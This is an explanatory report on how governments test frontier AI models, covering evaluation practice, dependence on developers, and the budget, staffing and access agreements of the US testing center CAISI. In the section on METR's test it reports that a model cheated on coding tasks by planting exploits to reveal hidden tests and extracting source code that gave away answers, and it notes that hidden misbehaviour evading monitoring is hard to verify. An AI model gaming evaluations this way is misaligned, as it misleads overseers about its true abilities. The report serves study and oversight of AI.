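# Government capacity to test AI systems, and the risk of depending on industry's own tests

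## What testing an AI system requires, and how a government comes to depend on the developer

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what the systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. Specialists call a structured test of this kind an evaluation. Testing focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies (the developers) train. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, is responsible for this work, particularly through its AI testing center, CAISI. The United Kingdom created an AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the European Commission has an AI Office that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

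Developers also test their models, and some hire outside firms to do it. A government could use those results instead of paying for its own tests. How far it can rely on them depends on what testing requires and how much of that only the developer can provide.

### Measuring, testing and licensing

A standards body writes agreed technical specifications or measurement methods. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and describes how to test whether a sample withstands it. Manufacturers can use any material that meets the standard, and the standards body does not have to test any pipes itself.

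NIST's work on AI follows the same pattern. It publishes measurement methods, such as the statistical models for benchmark results in its *New Report*. It runs reference tests, such as its AI Technology Evaluation (Defense One, 2026), that give every participant the same unseen data and the same scoring. It also writes guidance, such as the voluntary draft that *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks (fixed sets of test items), run them, and report the results.

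Testing a product is separate from stating that it meets a requirement. Carnahan and Phelps define a test as determining a characteristic by a specified method. A statement that the product meets a requirement is an attestation, which is called a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer makes it and a certification if an independent body does. A licence is a legal permission, which an authority can refuse. The US rules for radio transmitters come close to licensing, because the Federal Communications Commission requires certification by private bodies it has approved.

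UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says the science of evaluation is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The institute is also not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) pointed out, and developers decide whether to release their models. A developer's own safety report most resembles a supplier's declaration, but it is usually not based on an agreed standard. Carnahan and Phelps note that regulators tend to accept such declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties are suitable, or where someone can take the product off the market. A model can't be taken off the market once its trained parameters are on thousands of private computers.

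### One evaluation, step by step

A government that wants to test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack can find much of the procedure in *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU.

The tester first chooses a risk and defines exactly what to measure, such as whether the model can break into a server with a known flaw without human help. A broad question like "Is this model dangerous?" can't be scored. Choosing the right question takes knowledge of how attackers work, and UK AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm. Governments hold more of that information than companies do, so they are usually better placed to do this step.

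Evaluators also need tasks to give the model. In cyber evaluations, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer and a program can check the answer. Biology tasks are harder to design because nobody can safely ask a model to cause an outbreak. Evaluators write substitute tasks, and experts have to confirm that success on them is informative about the real danger. Evaluators also need human results for comparison, since a score of 10% means little until they know what a trained person would get. Specialists' time and secret test items are both scarce. The items have to stay secret because a model that has trained on them may score higher than its ability warrants. Universities, public laboratories, security firms and developers all employ the people who can write them.

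The tester also needs access to the model. After release, it can often buy access like any customer, but the developer decides whether to provide access before release or to any special version. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, which is the working text the model produces before its answer. Versions without safeguards matter because when a model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether it could have helped. Testers depend less on the developer when a model's weights are published, since anyone can download and modify it. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capability of one such model, Kimi K3, and UK AISI published the assessment in 2026.

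Testers who have access to a model must still find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its full ability, because a plain question rarely does. This work is called elicitation. The tester might give the model a command line, let it produce several answers and keep the best, or set up copies to criticise one another. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A tester who rushes this work can therefore report a model as harmless when an attacker who took more time would find that it isn't.

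Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities. If the tester tunes its prompts on the same items it later scores, the score reflects that tuning. The International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, then roughly 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. Developers have an advantage in elicitation because they know how their models behave and have had months to practise. OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its coding software, which was useful but also suggests that OpenAI held knowledge METR needed.

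Running a test takes computing power, engineers and time. UK AISI described a light, automated round as a few days of testing, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, and a deep one with expert attackers or human trials can take several weeks. Software is the smallest difficulty, because UK AISI wrote an open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, which CAISI also uses.

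After a test run, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, because a low average score doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or answered in the wrong format. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint UK AISI and CAISI paper, gives as its worked example a scanner that searches the records of 40 hacking tasks for refusals. According to NIST, CAISI has evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript by hand, so it had language models look for cheating using a written rubric. People still have to check a sample of what such models flag.

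Whoever runs a test holds the transcripts, so a government that relies on a developer's internal tests depends on the developer to release them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) predicts that companies will resist releasing them, citing trade secrets, privacy and the leaking of test items, and proposes redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators.

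Scoring and reporting are the last steps. Evaluators score by exact match where they can, and otherwise by expert judgement or with a language model that applies the experts' rubric. The report should state the uncertainty, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. The GPT-5.6 Sol test shows that these steps involve more than clerical work.

### A result that depended on the scorer

METR tests models on software tasks that take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at over 100. METR uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

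GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
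|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same runs. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense because cheating does not show that the model can do the work, although a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting it as a success rewards the model for flaws in the test, but somebody worried about a system that gets its way by any available means may want that number. Discarding the run looks neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

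A developer that scored its own model could have published any of these figures and given a reasonable explanation for it. It might prefer the high figure in an advertisement and the low one in a safety report. A reader without the transcripts could not tell that the developer had picked the figure that suited it.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the outside measurement had failed, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

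The report also needed OpenAI's approval. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the text. METR says that both sides understood the review to be a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still considered the exercise an excellent step forward. Both positions are reasonable, since the test gave the public information it would otherwise lack, and OpenAI could have enforced the terms differently.

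### What it costs to look harder

The cost of testing is unusually easy to see in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved as of August. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

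Epoch then ran more attempts with Astra outside the official protocol, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the number of problems solved rose to five. The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing. Astra solved two of the five problems only once in three attempts each. Most of the other 63 problems got two to five attempts each, 172 in all, and none was solved.

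When a public agency reports that a model could not do a task, it has shown only that the model could not do it at that budget, with that set-up, in that number of tries. If the task had been an attack instead of a theorem, an agency that stopped at $20,000 would have missed three of the five successes, and could not have known how many more a tester with more money might find.

The lack of a published price list also disrupted Epoch's test of OpenAI's Astra. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Epoch's software metered spending at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572, and Epoch had to recompute every cost afterwards and disqualify one solution that had gone over budget. The budget display shown to the model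 was wrong throughout, which may have affected how the model worked.

The developers' own achievements are even harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders can count the solved problems but not the attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch's official test of five models, with one attempt and $300 for each problem, had given little indication that this would happen.

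### Forms of dependence

A tester depends on a developer for access when the developer decides whether and when the tester sees the model, and which version. It depends on the developer for methods and data when the developer supplies the tasks, scoring rules or comparison figures. Even good practice can create this second kind of dependence. The International Network tells evaluators to check that early results roughly match the scores developers report, and to investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model, but it doesn't help when the developer's score is in doubt.

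A tester depends on the developer for any information it cannot get from the model's answers, including prices, training methods and internal incidents. METR knew about some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour only because OpenAI shared reports of it. An agency depends on developers for staff when it recruits its specialists from them and expects to lose them to developers again. These specialists bring skills that government badly needs, but they may hesitate to embarrass a past or future employer. A tester that relies on a company's fees, free computing or free use of its models may lose that support after an unwelcome finding. A tester under a confidentiality agreement may also need the developer's permission to publish.

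UK AISI wants independent evaluators to verify companies' claims and also to help companies fix weaknesses, which requires working with them directly. This cooperation becomes dependence only when the government would be unable to tell if a developer's claim were wrong.

Whether an agency depends on the developer varies more with the claim being tested than with the agency. If a developer says its released model cannot complete a certain kind of attack, a competent agency with a budget can buy access and attempt the attack with the model. Success would disprove the claim, although failure would prove little. The developer might also say that its internal monitoring would catch a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot validate this, because doing so would take deep access to internal systems. The same agency could therefore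 test the first claim independently and still depend entirely on the developer for the second.

Five questions locate the dependence in any particular arrangement:

1. Who chooses the test? Whoever does so also decides which risks nobody looks for.
2. Who runs it? The runner controls the elicitation and the scoring, and keeps the transcripts.
3. Who pays? The budget limits how hard the tester can look, and the payer may be able to end the work.
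4. Who controls access to the model? This includes access to versions without safeguards, and the number of days before release.
5. Who decides what is published? A finding that stays confidential may still inform ministers, but outsiders cannot check it.

An evaluator can run its own tests and still depend on the developer. METR ran and scored its own tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI controlled METR's access to the model and had to approve the report.

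## NIST's AI center: its tasks, money and staff

Congress has given CAISI, the US government's main body for testing frontier models, $10 million a year. Three people led it between April and July 2026, and in the autumn the Trump administration renamed it for the second time.

### Three names

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The terms of a federal loan to the institute give a fair idea of its early purpose. The money was for developing best practices in risk management, testing models for "dual-use" capabilities (those with both harmless and harmful uses), and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger center, quotes these terms in its study of what the center should cost.

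In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments. NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on AI measurement. It became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

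The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The new name appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on 12 October. NIST introduces all of its AI work on a web page titled *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on 30 September. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, also titles its equivalent page *Super Intelligence*, so the new wording goes beyond NIST.

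This second renaming seems to have changed the center's vocabulary more than its mandate. In its 2027 budget request, written before the change, NIST described the center's work as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The center's current page uses the same phrase with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". NIST does not define the term there, and for practical purposes it means AI.

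### The tasks

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, which appear to carry over Lutnick's statement of June 2025:

- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons;
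- assess how capable American and adversary systems are, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and who is ahead internationally;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for US dominance of international standards.

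NIST also calls the center industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. The same few people must therefore find dangerous abilities in American companies' products, keep those companies willing to cooperate, and argue against foreign rules that would bind them. A center can do all three honestly, but finding that a US model is dangerous would help the foreign regulators whose rules it is supposed to oppose. None of the center's listed tasks lets it require a developer to hand over a model.

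The White House gave the center more tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP sorts the center's tasks under the plan and Lutnick's statement into four groups: bringing frontier AI expertise into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the field and running the evaluations, and distributing the findings. The center would collaborate with DARPA, the military research agency, run hackathons to attract talent, and draw on classified information about foreign AI projects. It would also help establish an information-sharing center where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

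IFP notes that the White House wrote the plan with "should" rather than "shall", so agencies don't have to follow its recommendations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress hasn't written the center's responsibilities into law either. This administration or a later one could therefore take them away without a vote in Congress.

### Ten million dollars a year

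Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2026 runs from October 2025 through September 2026.) IFP, however, gives the 2026 sum as "up to" $10 million.

The center also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. NIST spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP and Transformer both count half of it toward 2026 to arrive at a budget of about $15 million. NIST's 2025 accounts include a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernization from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This may be part of the loan, but NIST does not identify it as such.

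A loan is a poor way to fund a permanent testing staff. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that from February 2024 agencies had to repay at least half of any new investment from the fund, and that since May 2025 the fund has prioritized projects that repay in full. CAISI may therefore owe $5 million or more out of later budgets. The loan period also ended with fiscal 2026, so if NIST spent the money on schedule, the center's funding fell from about $15 million a year to about $10 million on 1 October 2026.

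A much larger figure, $55 million, also appears in discussions of NIST's AI budget. It covers all of NIST's AI research and measurement science, including CAISI's $10 million, according to a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and some two dozen other organisations, including IFP, sent to House appropriators in April. The rest pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST, so quoting $55 million as the budget for testing frontier models overstates it more than fivefold. NIST's own tables list a slightly higher total for 2026, $56 million, and a base of $11 million for CAISI.

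### The request for 2027

The Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* assigns $11 million of the $16 million increase to rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

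NIST also set a target for CAISI to publish eight testing reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year by 2029 if it receives the extra $16 million, compared with four in 2027 and five a year by 2029 if it doesn't. The number of published reports is a weak measure of the center's work because it leaves out tests whose results stay inside the government. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, so the center could miss the target while testing as much as planned.

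NIST officials have also given the request as $28 million, up from $11 million, in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation of 16 June (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Inflation probably explains the difference. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but the submission counts about $0.9 million of that as an inflation adjustment and only $16.1 million as new work. The presentation seems to have credited CAISI with the full $17 million.

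The administration requested new money for only one NIST programme, AI. It proposed cutting quantum science by 32%, biotechnology by 35%, and fundamental and applied metrology, the core science of measurement, by about a fifth. The cuts could affect CAISI, since it is supposed to evaluate biological and chemical risks and could draw on biologists elsewhere in the agency.

IFP objects that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Those two models were much more capable than earlier ones of carrying out large cyberattacks without human help, and IFP says the government was largely unprepared for them.

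### Where the appropriation stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for NIST and related agencies by 32 votes to 28, on party lines, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), on 12 November 2026. The text is marked as a draft for preparing the committee's debate, so not even the committee has voted on it yet. The Senate figure below comes from the committee majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

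| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | House committee | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | $1,847 million | $854 million | $1,300 million | $1,100 million |
| NIST's laboratory programmes | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million | not in the summary |
| CAISI | $10 million | $27 million | not in NIST's comparison | not in the summary |

The totals overstate the cuts because the 2026 figure includes about $663 million for projects that members of Congress chose, many of them outside NIST. The administration left these projects out of its request. Funding for the laboratory programmes is a better guide to CAISI's prospects because the center's money comes from that account. The House committee would give these programmes slightly less than the administration requested and 14% less than in 2026. For CAISI to get $27 million under the House bill, NIST's other laboratories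 would have to give up more than the administration proposed.

Congress had passed none of the regular appropriations for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A temporary law signed on 2 September continues funding until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). By mid-November, the chair of the Senate committee, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). CAISI therefore began the year with neither the increase nor any assurance of getting it, and can hardly offer jobs to 34 people in that position.

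### Staff and pay

NIST's budget submission has no separate headcount for CAISI. Positions for all of NIST's AI work rose from 81 in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while positions in NIST's laboratory account fell from 2,675 to 2,450, or 8%. Many laboratory positions were already empty. The laboratories used only 2,218 staff-years of work in 2025, about 17% fewer than the number of positions.

NIST's accounts for 2025 suggest that money may not be CAISI's only constraint. NIST had $51 million for AI that year and committed $38 million of it, then planned to commit $70 million in 2026. It also filled the equivalent of only 67 of its 81 AI positions. NIST does not give the reason, and these figures cover its whole AI programme, so CAISI may have spent all of its own funds. Even so, they suggest that CAISI would need time to hire staff and run more tests after a sudden increase in funding.

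The 34 new positions in the 2027 request include five AI research scientists, five evaluations scientists, two senior specialists in cyber offence and three support staff. NIST budgets pay of either $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each scientist and engineer. It assumes that positions will be vacant for a quarter of the time in the first year, so they would provide about 25 staff-years.

IFP thinks CAISI needs to pay more than that. It uses $195,200 as the typical salary for a CAISI specialist, which was the top 2025 salary in Washington on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. NIST's two rates are 13% and 26% lower. For senior researchers and team leaders, IFP says NIST would need to exceed the cap, which it can do through special authorities for senior scientific staff or by hiring outside the normal civil service rules.

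Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, and he proposed recruiting them for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods of government service. A low salary is easier to accept for a few years, but many of CAISI's testers would then expect to return to the companies whose models they test.

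Low pay has not deterred every strong candidate. Transformer describes the center as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and is now CAISI's head of AI safety. Some people evidently accept the lower pay for the work or the access, but it is unknown whether enough would do so to staff a center several times larger.

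### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer says the removal was attributed partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. If so, his work at one of the few companies that train frontier models counted against him for political reasons, which could put off other Anthropic researchers.

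Chris Fall took over the center and resigned in July, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters, relaying the story, said the three would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross to co-manage the center. The Information's source, a White House official, cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

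The move might give the center more influence. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that CAISI had tested "the model" days beforehand, with little apparent effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members were fighting over. Officials who work beside the decision-makers could at least make sure the test results reach them. But the move would also bring political staff closer to the choice of what to test and what to report. Losing three senior people would also reduce the center's capacity to run tests, since it has perhaps a few dozen staff.

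### What a fully equipped center would cost

IFP estimated the cost of carrying out all the tasks set out in Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan. It interviewed members of leading evaluation organisations and compared the center's staffing with that of bodies such as UK AISI. It arrived at two budgets, $26 million a year for a "limited" center and $84 million for an "equipped" one.

IFP estimates that one specialist would cost the center about $350,000 a year. It multiplies the $195,200 salary by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings, equipment and other internal costs. It derived the multiplier from NIST's accounts for 2025, leaving out research contracts, grants and outside services. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, if the center bought nothing else.

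IFP's figure of $350,000 per staff-year is reasonable and perhaps a little low, judging by NIST's request for 2027. NIST requested an increase of $16.1 million, or about $640,000 per staff-year. About $6.5 million of that is for research contracts, grants and outside services, which IFP leaves out. Without them, the cost is roughly $380,000 per staff-year, even though NIST assumes lower salaries than IFP does.

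IFP then costs the four groups of tasks. For the equipped center, bringing expertise into government would take $3.5 million, developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million, monitoring and running the evaluations $13.7 million, and distributing findings and working on standards with industry and other countries $10.2 million. These add up to $52 million, which leaves $32 million to explain. IFP fills the gap with support staff and three percentages. If the $52 million consists entirely of staff costs, the amounts come out roughly as follows:

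| Item | IFP's rule | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups of tasks | Specialists at about $350,000 each | $52.0 million |
| Leadership and support staff | One for every 6 to 10 technical staff | $12.7 million |
| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7 million |
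| Total | | $84.0 million |

The $12.7 million for leadership and support is what remains after the other items. It would pay for about 36 people alongside some 149 specialists, or one for every four, which is more than IFP's rule of one for every six to ten would suggest. Under that rule, the total would be between $74 million and $79 million. IFP may have applied the ratio to several support teams separately, which would explain the difference. IFP also adds 10% for overhead to a cost per person that already includes most overhead. IFP writes "up to" $84 million, and that figure is best read as the top of a range that starts around $75 million.

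The computing budget is more likely to be too small. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If an equipped center did 40 in one year, a computing budget of $5.7 million would provide about $140,000 for each. That is plenty for a routine round, but Epoch AI's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems cost $220,000 or more.

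NIST's request also suggests a higher share for computing. It sets aside $1.8 million of CAISI's increase for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges, together 23% of the new money. Not all of that is for computing, but some cloud services probably come under other headings. IFP's 8% is plausible for a center that mostly buys access to models and runs standard tests on them. It would not cover sustained elicitation on every important model, and a center that ran short of computing might have to accept it free from the developers.

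### The comparison with Britain

IFP argues that $84 million is modest because the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as the UK does. IFP does not state the totals behind the $850 million figure, which is hard to reproduce. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or just under $90 million. US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion a year, about four times total UK public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion ($1.75 trillion). On those totals, the equivalent US budget would be about $360 million.

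With the same UK AISI budget, IFP's figure of $850 million would require total UK spending of about $740 billion, less than half of what the British public sector spends. IFP may have counted only part of UK spending, such as the budgets of central government departments, or used a larger budget for UK AISI. The lower figure of $360 million still supports IFP's general point, since it is about 24 times what CAISI had in 2026.

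A share of public spending is a strange way to size a testing center, because testing a model for help with bioweapons costs the same in London as in Washington, and the model is usually the same one. A larger country can more easily afford the tests but does not need more of them. The US has some reasons to spend more than the UK, since most frontier developers are American and CAISI is also supposed to track Chinese systems, but these reasons don't depend on the size of the federal budget. IFP's estimate is a better argument because it is based on the center's tasks.

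### Whether a small center is enough

IFP provides some of the best support for the opposing view. It says that industry "already excels at general capability evaluations", which test how well a model writes code, reasons or answers questions. Developers have strong commercial reasons to run these tests, and buyers can compare the results. IFP therefore assigns few staff to such tests even in the $84 million version.

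If the government leaves general testing to industry, it only has to test for the threats on which it holds secret information and for backdoors in foreign models, which no American developer is responsible for finding. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests. It also expects most of the technical effort to come early, because a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs a major update. On this view, a center the size of the 2027 request could do the essential work. IFP's limited center, at $26 million, would run basic tests for the critical risks on new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards meetings. It would have to give up the hackathons and the work with DARPA, and it could do little for the information-sharing center.

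The weakest part of this case is the assumption that tests last. Epoch's Erdős benchmark lost a quarter of its unsolved problems within about two months. Tests of dangerous abilities may not go out of date that fast, but if every new model passes a test, the government can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous. Writing harder tasks and repeating the elicitation for each new model are recurring costs.

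Leaving general testing to industry also leaves the government unable to check the results. IFP says in a footnote that CAISI should still run and review some general tests, both as an independent evaluator and because government may need more precise measurements than companies do. A few specialists could find wrong published scores by repeating a sample of developers' tests, and developers who expect such checks have a reason to be careful. The argument for a small center is stronger if the center is free to choose which results to check and can get the models it needs.

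CAISI has so far done more than 40 evaluations on a very small budget. But Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI, which has more than three times as many staff, and none discovered by CAISI. The developers wrote those documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the comparison doesn't prove that CAISI missed anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that with a budget of $20 million, CAISI could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to give CAISI that sum, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

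## NIST's AI center: voluntary access and unpublished results

CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test an American frontier model before its release, and the administration's permission to publish what it finds. In May 2026 the center announced agreements that brought the number of developers supplying it with models to five. A month later, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

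### What the agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the center in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both companies later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier lab now takes part, but Meta is not among the five companies with agreements.

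NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main terms. CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

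The agreements also cover testing in classified environments, where testers can use the government's secret information about threats. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the Department of Energy or the intelligence agencies would presumably lead the classified ones.

### What the agreements leave to the developer

NIST's announcement mentions no requirement for developers to submit every model, allow a minimum number of days for testing, or delay a release if CAISI finds a danger. NIST calls any changes that follow from a test "voluntary product improvements". The announcement also mentions no requirement for CAISI or the developer to publish results.

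It also mentions no fixed term, notice period or penalty for leaving. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer could presumably end one just by telling CAISI. It could attract less attention by keeping the agreement but not offering its next model, or by handing the model over too late for a thorough test. Transformer points out that if CAISI does find something serious, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen.

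Developers still have good reasons to cooperate. They want federal customers, and CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models when agencies buy them. They also know that the government can restrict a model by other means. Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI during a public dispute with the administration. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still pending when Anthropic's renegotiated agreement became public in May.

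The agreements therefore seem more durable than their legal form suggests. But CAISI has not recently published a damaging report on an American model, so it is hard to predict how a developer would react to one.

### How CAISI tests a model it can download

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of models that companies had not released. It has published far fewer reports. NIST's list of the center's publications includes two joint pre-release tests with UK AISI, both from late 2024. Since then CAISI has published four assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July.

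NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes an evaluation for which the center needed no permission. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, GPQA-Diamond, which is a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score matched DeepSeek's, so CAISI had probably set up the model correctly. It then ran nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

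Two of the nine use test items that are not public. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, which requires the model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few outside parties may have seen them.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

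p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models, then converts θ to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

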